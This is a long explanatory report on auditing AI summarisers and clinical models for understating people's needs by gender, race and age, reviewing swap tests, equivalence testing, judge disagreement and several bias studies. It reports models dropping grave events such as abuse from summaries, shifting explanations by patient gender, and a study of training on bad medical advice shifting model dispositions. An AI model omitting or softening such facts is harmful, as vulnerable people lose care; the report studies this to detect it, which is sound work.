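### Harmless gaps and rare, serious omissions

A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. With 100,000 pairs, the test above would detect a gap of 0.009, or about one need in 110 sounding a step milder. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but with 4,472 biographies the p-value was below 0.1%. Making the person a woman consistently pushed the model towards "nurse", but rarely far enough to change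 its answer.

Dividing the gap between groups by the noise measures how easy the gap is to detect, which is a poor guide to harm. In *FairPair* (2024), which scores gender bias this way, larger models had smaller gaps than smaller models but higher scores, because their output varied less. The evaluator should decide before the test how large a gap would matter to the service.

Missing a real difference is more dangerous than reporting a false one. Suppose that in 500 pairs a summariser omits a risk of choking from five women's summaries and from none of the men's. If gender made no difference, the probability that all five omissions would affect the same gender is 2/32, or about 6%, so the result isn't significant even before any correction. The omissions also don't affect the average severity shift if the evaluator leaves omitted needs out of that average. Even if the summaries had included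 all five risks but made each sound 3 points milder, the average over 500 pairs would have moved by only 0.03 points.

Evaluators should therefore report the worst cases as well as the mean. For each group, they can count the omissions of critical facts and give the share of needs that became milder by two points or more. Someone should read each of these cases and generate new summaries of the record. If the model omits the choking risk from 12 of 50 new summaries of the woman's record and one of 50 of the man's, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These counts should exclude the original summaries, because the evaluator picked the record for its bad result.

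Finding no grave omissions in 300 summaries is only mildly reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a service that writes 10,000 summaries a year, that rate would affect 100 people a year.

Averages can also hide a shift in one type of need. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether training on bad medical advice changed a model's behaviour in other areas. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not move, although some individual traits shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two traits with the clearest shifts, and the drop on one of them shrank from about 18 percentage points to 12. The largest of several gaps is usually partly due to chance, so an evaluator who finds a gap for one type of need, such as falls, should confirm it on new records.

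### What can a null result rule out?

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. The smallest gap it had an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. With 100 pairs and a variance of 1.0, the standard error is 0.1, so that gap is about 0.28, and the test would often miss a gap of 0.2. Anyone who reports a null result should state this smallest detectable gap.

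To show that a summariser treats two groups alike, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses the largest tolerable gap in advance, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) lies entirely within that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 in either direction and the measured gap is 0.02. With 784 pairs, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so the summariser passes. With 100 pairs, it runs from −0.14 to 0.18, so the result is inconclusive.

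Young and Matthews used this method on 50 cases written by clinicians. In 237 of 238 comparisons, they could rule out a difference between patient groups of more than a quarter of a point on a pain scale from 0 to 10. That is much stronger evidence than the lack of a significant result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested name swaps in decisions such as hiring and lending, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. On its rating scale, however, it could only rule out gaps above 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 that earlier research had reported.

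An evaluator can check the whole procedure by comparing two sets of summaries of the same unchanged records. About 5% of these comparisons should show a significant difference by chance. When Kaplan ran the equivalent check on 40 versions of the models, two showed a significant difference on the main measure, which matches the expected 5%.

### Would another judge find the same gap?

None of these statistics protects against a judge that scores the summaries badly. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three models answer questions from simulated mental health patients, and three LLM judges label the treatment advice in the answers. The judges' average agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.118). For the same answers, Olmo's labels showed that patients who wrote with few details got more advice to see a clinician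 than those who wrote carefully, while Qwen's labels showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant.

The treatment labels showed no significant gap by gender or race. Across the study, whether a difference was significant depended on which model answered and which one judged. The judges were small models, and one of them returned yes in nearly every case on two of the three labels, so better judges would probably agree more often. But Olmo and Qwen contradicted each other on writing style even though they agreed more than any other pair of judges on the other labels.

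Adding items to a benchmark doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge if the same judge scores them all. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark. Ordinary standard errors ignore this variation, and in two applications they were 53% to 70% too small.

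In a swap test, the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, which removes any harshness the judge applies equally to everyone but not the judge's reaction to a particular style. If one judge gives lower severity ratings to sentences that begin "The text describes" and another ignores the phrase, Gemma will appear to understate women's needs more with the first judge than with the second.

Evaluators should use several judges from different developers and report the gap for each, along with how well the judges agree. Reporting only the average score would hide disagreements. If two judges show a gap of 0.1 and a third shows none, the majority may be wrong, so the evaluator should have social workers rate the summaries on which the judges differ.

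## What do swap tests miss, and which designs fill the gap?

A swap test isolates how a summariser responds to a name, title or pronoun. Care services need to know, more broadly, whether the summariser understates one group's needs in the records staff write. Those records differ between groups in content and wording as well as in names and pronouns. Better pairs can address some objections to swap tests, but addressing others requires designs that use real texts unaltered.

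### Names signal class as well as race

If a model writes a milder summary for someone with a distinctively Black name, the cause may be race or something else the name suggests. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the US which race or ethnicity they associated with different names. The names came from New York birth records, which also give the mothers' education. About 92% of children called DaQuan and 92% of those called Jabari had Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Respondents recognised names typical of less educated Black mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, and names typical of more educated Black mothers only 59.5% of the time.

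Gaddis didn't ask what social class the names suggested. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* reports five surveys, with 11,530 respondents in total, in which Americans tended to think that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. A gap between the summaries for DaQuan and those for a white-sounding name could therefore be partly class bias.

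There is less evidence about region and age. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) showed that the probability that someone with a given surname is of a particular race also depends on the racial make-up of the area where they live. People may not adjust for this, since Gaddis found no substantive difference between New Yorkers and other Americans in how they perceived first names. The survey didn't test what age a name suggests.

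The best way to separate race from class is to vary class among the names used for each race. If the summaries for DaQuan and Jabari are equally mild, class is an unlikely explanation. If only DaQuan's are mild, the cause could be class, or the model may not have associated Jabari with being Black. Adding a surname makes the racial signal clearer. In the survey, surnames common among Black Americans raised recognition of the Black first names from 75.0% to 82.5%.

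Gender swaps largely avoid the problem if they keep the surname and change only the title and pronouns, since "Mr Smith" and "Mrs Smith" suggest much the same class and region. Whether the model reacted to race or class makes little difference to a person who waits longer for a visit because a summary understated their need, but it matters more to an evaluator who has to say what kind of bias the model has.

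### Can a test switch someone's gender?

Some critics think that experiments with swapped names rest on a mistaken view of race and gender. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that race is a system of social meanings that affects how others interpret everything else about a person, not a trait that an experimenter can add to otherwise identical people. For example, an employer may value the same high school diploma differently on a Black and a white applicant's résumé, because segregation left their schools unequal. The experimenter could list a better school for the Black applicant, but then the résumés would no longer match.

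Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument about sex. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. It assumes modularity, meaning that a researcher could alter one link without disturbing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society, so nobody can hold them fixed while changing sex alone.

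Two care records that differ only in gender can suggest different needs. In an invented example, a swap test changes "He cannot cook, and his wife has just died" to "She cannot cook, and her husband has just died". If the couple married in the 1960s, he may never have learned to cook. She probably cooked for decades, so her record may point to a recent loss of ability, perhaps from dementia.

There are three good replies. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that these experiments change a signal of race, not race itself. Someone who asks whether an employer discriminated last week isn't asking how the applicant would have fared after a whole life as a member of another race. This reply fits summarisers especially well, because a person's gender can affect the summary only through signals in the text the model is given.

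Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, compare race with colour. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Similarly, changing someone's race always changes some of the lower-level features that make it up. Researchers can still run a causal test, but they have to say which features are part of race and which are separate from it. In a care audit, an evaluator might count titles, pronouns and the word "widow" as part of gender, but not cooking. Critics could then dispute the list or run the test with a different one.

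The third reply comes from Kohler-Hausmann, who accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but argues that they are convincing because most people agree that applicants with those credentials should be treated the same, not because the experimenter has isolated race. An evaluator therefore needs a reason to think that the two summaries should match. This reason is usually easier to find for a summariser, which only has to pass on what is in the record, than for an employer, who has to judge what a diploma is worth. If the record includes "cannot wash without help", the reader needs to know that about a man as much as about a woman. The cooking example is harder, since a good summary might give the problem more prominence in the woman's case.

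The dispute also affects what a test can prove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination. They point out that if the two are equivalent, experiments measuring that effect could establish or discredit claims in court. A company whose summariser has passed a swap test should claim only that changing the tested words made no detectable difference, not that the summariser treats women fairly.

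### Records without a fair swap

Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, but acknowledges that a summary should sometimes differ by gender. Rickman also calls models' handling of gender-specific circumstances an important policy question.

The harm from understatement may be greatest in these records. Suppose "Her son hits her when she refuses him money" in a record becomes "There are some tensions in the family" in the summary. Staff who see only the summary could leave her in danger. A swap test would miss this error because the evaluator would have excluded her record before any model summarised it.

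Excluding such records from the swap test is reasonable, but evaluators can still compare each summary with its source, using key facts and the 0 to 4 severity ratings. To compare groups, they could match different conditions that clinicians consider equally serious, such as a breast cancer in a woman's record and a prostate cancer in a man's. This comparison would be rougher, because a model might handle the two illnesses differently for reasons unrelated to gender.

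Some swaps should change the summary, as in the earlier haemoglobin example. The solution is to ask an expert whether the ideal outputs should differ. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) included this question in a form for rating pairs of medical answers. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias in pairs whose actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the similarity of the actual answers had no clear relationship with the bias they reported. The form therefore works best for identifying suspicious differences and is less helpful for judging whether a justified difference is the right size.

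Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, used the same form on 84 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. One pair answered whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, who was white in one version and Hispanic in the other. GPT-4o answered yes both times, but for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and fears of addiction. All three palliative care physicians who rated the pair said that the ideal answers should not differ and that the actual answers showed bias.

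Across all 84 pairs, 26% of the physicians' ratings reported bias. The physicians could see each patient's identity, which may have made them more inclined to find bias. In the opioid example, the white patient's answer also mentioned addiction when it advised the doctor to consider any history of substance use disorders. Only the Hispanic patient's answer linked the issue to culture, so the two answers did differ, but by less than one might expect from the unanimous verdict.

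### Bias that both versions share

A swap test can't detect bias that was already in the source. Suppose a man and a woman both need help every time they wash, which is a 3 on the severity scale. The social worker writes that he "cannot wash without help" (3) and that she "sometimes needs a hand" (2). A summariser that repeats these phrases will also repeat them when the genders are swapped, so the test finds no gap. But a reader of the two original summaries still sees her need as one point milder than his.

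Swap tests are meant to isolate the summariser's bias from the social worker's, which is reasonable for deciding which model to buy. But a council that wants to know whether information about women's needs reaches the person allocating care has to compare the summary with evidence from outside the note, such as a recording of the visit or a second assessor's ratings.

The summariser can also widen a gender difference already in the notes without reacting to gender. If a model tends to drop needs introduced with "she says" or "he says", and social workers use such phrases more often for women, it will drop more of women's needs. The summaries in every swap pair would still match, because both versions of the record contain such a phrase.

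Dialect and ways of describing symptoms raise the same difficulty. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" leaves a quotation such as "I can't complain, I get by" untouched. If the model takes such remarks literally, it will understate the needs of whichever group makes them more often. An evaluator could rewrite the quotations in another dialect, but this would alter many words at once and could change the meaning. It is safer to study how a model summarises people who actually speak differently.

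### Summaries of 154 life stories

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of real, unaltered interviews. The interviews came from a psychology study in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. The researchers used this part of 154 interviews, about 3,500 words on average. The dataset has never been public, so the models could not have learned it in training. Confidentiality also limited the researchers to models they ran on their own secure machines. They chose Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), and generated summaries with five random seeds for each model and interview.

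They then measured how each summary differed from the interviewee's own words. Some measures compared vocabulary and meaning. Others counted words about subjects such as family and leisure, or scored how pleasant, powerful, warm or competent the language sounded. For these scores, the change from source to summary was:

change = 2 × (summary − source) ÷ (|summary| + |source|)

If 2% of the words in an interview are about family, and 4% of the words in its summaries are, the change is 2 × (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.67. The researchers averaged the changes within each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) and compared the averages.

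The summaries reused interviewees' words about equally for every group, but preserved their meaning less evenly. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, Qwen's summaries were further from the original for Black men than for any other group. The smaller Llama model preserved meaning better for white men than for Black men or women, and the larger one preserved it better for white men than for white women. Earlier research suggests that models interpret white Americans' English better than Black Americans' English. This can't explain the result for white women, so Subbiah and colleagues suspect that more than dialect is involved.

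The summaries also made white men's stories sound more positive and raised their apparent competence the most. All three models made the language about Black men warmer. The summaries emphasized leisure more for white women than for Black women.

In a second condition, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions that disclosed the person's race and gender, such as "The interviewee is a Black man". They compared the values the model listed for that person with and without the sentence. With disclosure, the larger Llama model listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women, and the smaller one listed "perseverance" less often for Black women. Disclosure also led all three models to list self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men.

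### Grave events that disappeared

To check the automatic measures, three psychology students who were already working with the interviews read eight of them in full, two from each group, and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black people. They found gender stereotypes in 25% to 33% of the summaries about men, depending on the model, and in 8% to 12% of those about women. With only eight interviewees, one or two unusual life stories could account for these differences. The raters agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.44.

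The students' written comments are more relevant to understated need. They consistently noted that the models left out or glossed over serious events. Every model can shorten a story, but some of these omissions are hard to defend:

- Summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the interviewee's brother.
- One summary mentioned the murder of an interviewee's father in a matter-of-fact way.
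- A woman talked at length about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have led the model to avoid mentioning molestation. If so, a care summariser might also omit abuse, which is one of the subjects that swap tests tend to exclude. The instructions may also have contributed, since they called for five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, which favours stories of growth over accounts of harm. A council that asked for a summary of risks would probably see fewer of these omissions.

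The study can't show whether the models dropped grave events more often for one group. The researchers asked the students about omissions but discarded the answers because the students had wrongly assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview. Only the comments remain, and nobody used them to calculate rates.

Subbiah and colleagues caution that many of the statistically significant shifts are small and that some of the models may still be "good enough" to use. They tested dozens of differences at the 5% level, so chance probably produced a few of the significant shifts. They suggest, less cautiously, that larger models may be more biased, though they tested only three small models. The results for Black men's self-awareness or growth appeared in all three, so they deserve more confidence than any result from a single model.

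### Separating the model from the texts

Comparisons between real groups can mislead because the groups' texts differ. Suppose a summariser makes every need sound like a 2 on the severity scale. If women's records average 3 and men's average 2.5, the summaries understate severity by an average of 1 point for women and 0.5 for men. This looks like gender bias, but swapping the gender in a record would not change how severe the need sounds in the summary.

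The gap still matters, because the women lose more from the summaries than the men do. Fixing it requires a model that tracks severity better, and making the model ignore pronouns wouldn't help. Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing records of similar severity, length and subject, but they can't match them on everything.

Disclosure helps because the interview text stays the same. If a model lists "hard work" for a white man only after his race and gender are disclosed, nothing in his interview can explain the change. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that this comparison isolates the model's bias, which is mostly right, with three qualifications.

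An interview often reveals the person's gender before anyone discloses it, for example through the words "my husband". If the model has already reacted to that, disclosure adds little and the measured effect is too small. The effect also depends on the text, since disclosure can remove "perseverance" from a list only if the word was there to begin with. Any extra sentence might change the output, so an evaluator should also test an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

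A care evaluator could run the same test by removing names, titles and pronouns from real records and summarising each record with and without a sentence stating the person's gender. Stating "man" in some runs and "woman" in others would make it a swap test on real text. This would work only for records that don't otherwise reveal gender.

### Which ages survive in a summary?

Age is especially hard to swap. Changing an 84-year-old widow with dementia into a 34-year-old produces a very unusual person, and a drug trial in older people provides little evidence about children. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, therefore left their texts unaltered. They collected 44 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies: 15 about children, 14 about adults under 60 and 15 about older adults. Three models each wrote an abstract for every review, using the abstracts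 of the studies in it. The researchers then checked how many of the age-related terms in the published abstract, such as "young adults" or "aged 40 to 65", also appeared in the model's version.

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

All three models kept the fewest terms for adults, which is the opposite of what a bias against older people might produce. The evidence for this pattern is limited because the significance tests compared the models with each other within an age group, and didn't test whether a model treated the age groups differently. Adulthood may also be a less important detail in medical research, where people tend to mention age when patients are unusually young or old.

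The researchers combined retention with penalties in a Demographic Salience Score (DSS). With the weights they chose, it simplifies to:

DSS = share of age terms kept − penalty for unsupported age terms − penalty for excessive length

Negative results count as 0. For GPT-4.1 Nano's summaries about children, the score is 0.84 − 0.12 − 0 = 0.72. For adults, Qwen's score is 0, because it wrote very long summaries and added many age terms that weren't in the published abstract. Someone who saw only the score wouldn't know that Qwen had kept 78% of the terms. An evaluator looking for omissions should therefore report retention separately.

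The researchers compared each summary with the published review's abstract, not with the texts the model had read, so they would also count a term as "unsupported" if it appeared in one of the original studies but not in the abstract. In a care audit, the list of terms should come from the record itself.

Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. Qwen's retention for adults rose from 78% to 93%, but Qwen also added more unsupported terms. GPT-4.1 Nano's retention for adults fell from 81% to 62%. A council trying to fix a biased summariser by adding "this person is an older woman" to the instructions would need to test whether this makes the summaries better or worse.

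The retention rate is the most useful part of the method for care records. It works like completeness for one type of fact and has the same main weakness, since it doesn't detect when a summary keeps a diagnosis but makes it sound milder.

### Asking experts to look for harm

All these measures depend on the evaluator knowing what to count. Pfohl and colleagues developed an early complement, in which experts read a model's answers and use forms to check for six types of harm to health equity, including stereotypes, inaccuracies about particular groups and the potential to withhold opportunities, resources or information. The last type is the closest to understated need. Raters can use the forms on a single answer, on two models' answers to the same question, or on answers to two questions that differ in a detail such as the patient's race.

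The researchers also assembled 4,619 questions intended to provoke biased answers, and collected 17,099 ratings of answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 and of comparison answers. The results depended heavily on who was rating. On one mixed set of questions, health equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of their ratings and physicians in 7.8%, while members of the public reported it more often than either group. On the questions designed to provoke bias, the two expert groups reported similar rates, 12.6% and 14.1%.

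Experts also missed problems. One answer repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged it. If each reader has a one in five chance of noticing a problem, a panel of five will miss it about a third of the time. A rule that counts bias only when most raters agree would have counted none in this answer.

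Pfohl and colleagues studied answers to questions, so their bias rates don't measure bias in summaries. But Rickman recommends adding this kind of expert review to word counts, which can miss subtle changes in framing and tone. Reviewers of care summaries could read each record alongside its summary and note what a manager would wrongly conclude from the summary alone. They could also review the domestic violence cases that a swap test leaves out. If several reviewers noticed the same pattern, the evaluator could count how often it appears across all the summaries.

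### Which design detects which bias?

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Inclusion or linguistic bias triggered by a name, title or pronoun | Bias in the source, effects of dialect, and records with no fair swap |
| Source-to-summary shifts in real groups, as in Subbiah and colleagues | Larger losses for one group, including those due to dialect or style | Whether the model or a difference between the texts caused the gap |
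| Disclosure of the person's group | Bias triggered by an explicit label on a real text | Reactions to clues that the text already contained |
| Retention of listed terms, as in Aghaebe and colleagues | Inclusion bias for chosen facts, such as diagnoses | Milder wording of facts that remain |
| Expert review, as in Pfohl and colleagues | Unexpected harms, and differences that have no medical reason | Rare or subtle harms that most readers overlook |
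| Comparison with a recording or second assessment | Needs that the original note already understated | Needs that the person never mentioned and no assessor noticed |

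## Do other models and tasks show the same bias?

Other studies have not found a consistent bias against women like the one in Gemma's summaries. Models sometimes treat a patient differently when only the patient's gender or race changes, but which group is treated worse depends on the model and the task. Most of this evidence is indirect, because the researchers asked models to make a decision about a patient instead of summarising a record.

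### News summaries by newer models

*HALF* ran Steen and Markert's swap test on eight models. Five are from 2025, making them about a year newer than the models in Rickman's main comparison. Each model wrote one-sentence summaries of the male and female versions of 683 news articles. On all three measures, 0 means no bias.

| Model | Mentioning people from the article | Gendered words | Gender of invented people |
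|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.421 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.375 |
| o4-mini | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.314 |

The scores in the first column are small. Under Steen and Markert's formula, a model would get o4-mini's score of 0.088 if it mentioned people of one gender 52% of the time and people of the other 50% of the time. Claude 4's 0.500 for invented people is the highest possible score and means that everyone it added had the same gender, but a model that invented only one person across all 683 pairs would also score 0.500. *HALF* doesn't report how many people each model added.

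The results include no significance tests or noise floor, and they don't indicate which gender fared worse. They also can't show understatement, because none of the three measures reflects how serious a situation sounds. So the test neither confirms nor contradicts the Gemma finding.

*HALF* also combines results from nine areas, such as medicine, hiring and translation, into one fairness score. Claude 4 came first overall but sixth for summaries, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama came first for summaries and sixth overall. A council that chose a summariser by overall score could easily pick one of the worse ones. News summaries have the lowest weight in that score, on the grounds that readers can usually check the original article. Care summaries would deserve more weight, because they concern vulnerable people and a missed need can do lasting harm.

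### Discharge instructions for people with HIV

*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025) tested the written advice that patients take home from hospital. It used data on 100 hospital visits by people with HIV, including the main diagnosis and whether the HIV was under control. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) each wrote instructions for every visit four times, with the patient listed in turn as African American, Asian, Hispanic white and non-Hispanic white.

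The instructions barely differed by race. The researchers ran seven tests on each model's output, which measured how positive and subjective the text sounded, how easy it was to read, how many names of people, places and organisations it contained, and which words were most common. Of the 28 tests, only the one for names in GPT-4's instructions was significant (p = 0.047), and no two racial groups differed significantly after correction. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 28 tests.

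This is reasonable evidence against a large racial difference in tone, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that 100 visits may be too few. They also analysed the four groups as if they contained different patients, which loses most of the precision that swapping provides. If every word were an independent draw, the test statistic for the ten most common words would average about 27 by chance, but the four models' values were between 6 and 15. Instructions for the same visit repeat the same words, so a test that assumes independence will rarely detect a difference.

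The models also worked from a short table rather than from notes. A table that lists a diagnosis and whether it is under control gives a model little to leave out or soften.

### Pain ratings in November 2026

Young and Matthews ran their second pain experiment on 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They tested some models with more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. Each configuration read cases about a man or woman of one of four races, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to prescribe an opioid.

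No gap between white men and another group remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six did after a more lenient correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest gap in pain ratings was 0.17 points, for Black women, from the open-weight model Beam. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men when it reasoned before answering. In US emergency departments, by contrast, white patients have been more likely than others to receive an opioid. Differences in pain ratings between women and men had no consistent direction.

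The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the share of answers that gave the white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

The models also gave a one-sentence reason for every answer, which Young and Matthews saved but didn't analyse. They have published all of the roughly 58,000 responses, so another researcher could easily check the wording, for example by counting how often a model writes that a woman "reports" severe pain but that a man "has" it. That would be closer to a test of summaries than the pain ratings are.

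### Triage by race and sex

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of about 190 emergency cases, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models rated the urgency of each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

| Model | Average for men | Average for women | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.95 | 2.68 | Yes |
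| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.59 | 2.44 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.65 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.06 | No |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 2.48 | 2.49 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.86 | 2.87 | No |
| o3-mini | 2.87 | 2.87 | No |

All three significant differences favoured women. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap equals moving about one woman in four up a level. Some gaps were larger when the researchers combined race and sex. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Lee and colleagues write that every model showed some bias, but their table has no significant difference by sex, race or the combination for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini.

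Telling the models to reason step by step shrank the gap between men and women from 0.27 to 0.03 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.11 to almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku's gap fell by about half but remained significant. All the models ran at temperature zero, which can exaggerate a slight preference or hide it.

*EQUITRIAGE* set a very similar task, and DeepSeek's changes mostly disadvantaged women. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, even within one kind of task.

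### Rewording the patient's account

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o rewrote clinical cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or making the patient's account more emotional or more hesitant. The models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral.

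The researchers also looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewriting. On these, the models' accuracy changed as follows, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting:

| Model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | −14.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −3.5 |
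| MedGemma (27 billion) | −1.3 |

Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the way cases were selected almost guaranteed that it would be stable. The models' drops in accuracy are still informative, because random variation alone should not consistently lower it.

These averages combine gender changes with tone changes, and man-to-woman swaps with woman-to-man swaps, so they don't show whether women fared worse. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and often did so even more after the rewriting. That is the opposite of understating need, although some models also withheld care that patients needed.

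For GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, changes of tone harmed performance more than changes of gender. GPT-4o's accuracy across all the cases fell by 10.1 points when the patient's account became more emotional. If a service uses one model to summarise records and another to prioritise them, a change of tone introduced by the first might affect how the second prioritises them.

### Explanations that change with the patient

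Two studies looked at models' reasoning as well as their answers, so they are a little closer to studies of summaries. *MEDEQUALQA*, which changes only a patient's pronouns, measured how similar GPT-4.1's explanations were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The average similarity was 0.84 between explanations for the original questions and for versions with the gender swapped, and about 0.85 between either of these and explanations for versions that used "they". The researchers didn't measure the noise floor, so some or all of the difference may be noise. The comparison also combines male-to-female and female-to-male swaps, so it can't show whether the model favors either gender.

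The researchers read 200 of the less similar pairs from each comparison. In the comparison of original and gender-swapped questions, 167 of the 200 pairs differed in which symptom or condition the explanation treated as decisive, and only five differed in tone.

The paper emphasises that reasoning can shift while the diagnosis stays the same, but in three of its four printed examples the final answer changes too. In each, only one of the two explanations mentions an important test result. For instance, both versions of one question describe a child with fever and bleeding. The explanation for "they" cites a very low count of new red blood cells, and the diagnosis is bone marrow failure. The explanation for the girl doesn't mention the count, and the diagnosis is leukaemia.

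If both questions included the count, GPT-4.1 left out a decisive fact about the girl, the kind of omission a care evaluator worries about. However, the dataset also contains copies of each question with one finding deleted, and a mix-up between copies would produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't print the questions for these examples, so someone would have to check the published data to find out which happened.

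In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) looked for stereotypes in models' explanations, because biased wording can appear even when the answer doesn't change. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions with and without an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The openings described white, Black and Hispanic men and women. Adding one changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes in the explanations.

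These numbers probably overstate the bias. When a question didn't begin with the patient's age, the program made the patient 45, even if the case was about a newborn. A model might reasonably change its answer to a question that no longer makes sense. No clinician checked the flags, and the judge put 1,932 of them in a catch-all "Other" category. The totals also combine all six openings, so they don't show which patients the models stereotyped most.

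### Why decisions are a poor substitute for summaries

A model can make different decisions about two people and still summarise their records the same way. Suppose Mr and Mrs Hall both have chest pain, and a model uses gender to interpret the symptom, rating his case as more urgent because heart attacks are more common in men of his age. A summary requires less interpretation, so the model might write "severe chest pain for two hours" for both of them.

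The reverse is also possible, and is more worrying for a council that relies on decision tests. A model might recommend a visit for both Mr and Mrs Hall but write that he "cannot wash without help" and she "needs some help with washing". A yes-or-no decision is too coarse to show this difference. The model also bases its decision on the full record, whereas a manager may see only the summary.

A decision can even depend on a single fact. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A model that repeats the patient's number will rate men and women alike however it interprets the rest of the case, so its ratings provide no evidence about how it would describe them.

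### Google's response and later versions of Gemma

Google expected the third generation of Gemma to do better than the first, which Rickman had tested. The pain study, which included Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), provides some evidence on this. On the clinician-written cases, Gemma 3's pain ratings for white men differed from those for any other group by at most 0.07 points out of 10. When the cases stated race and sex, the model offered opioids equally often to every group.

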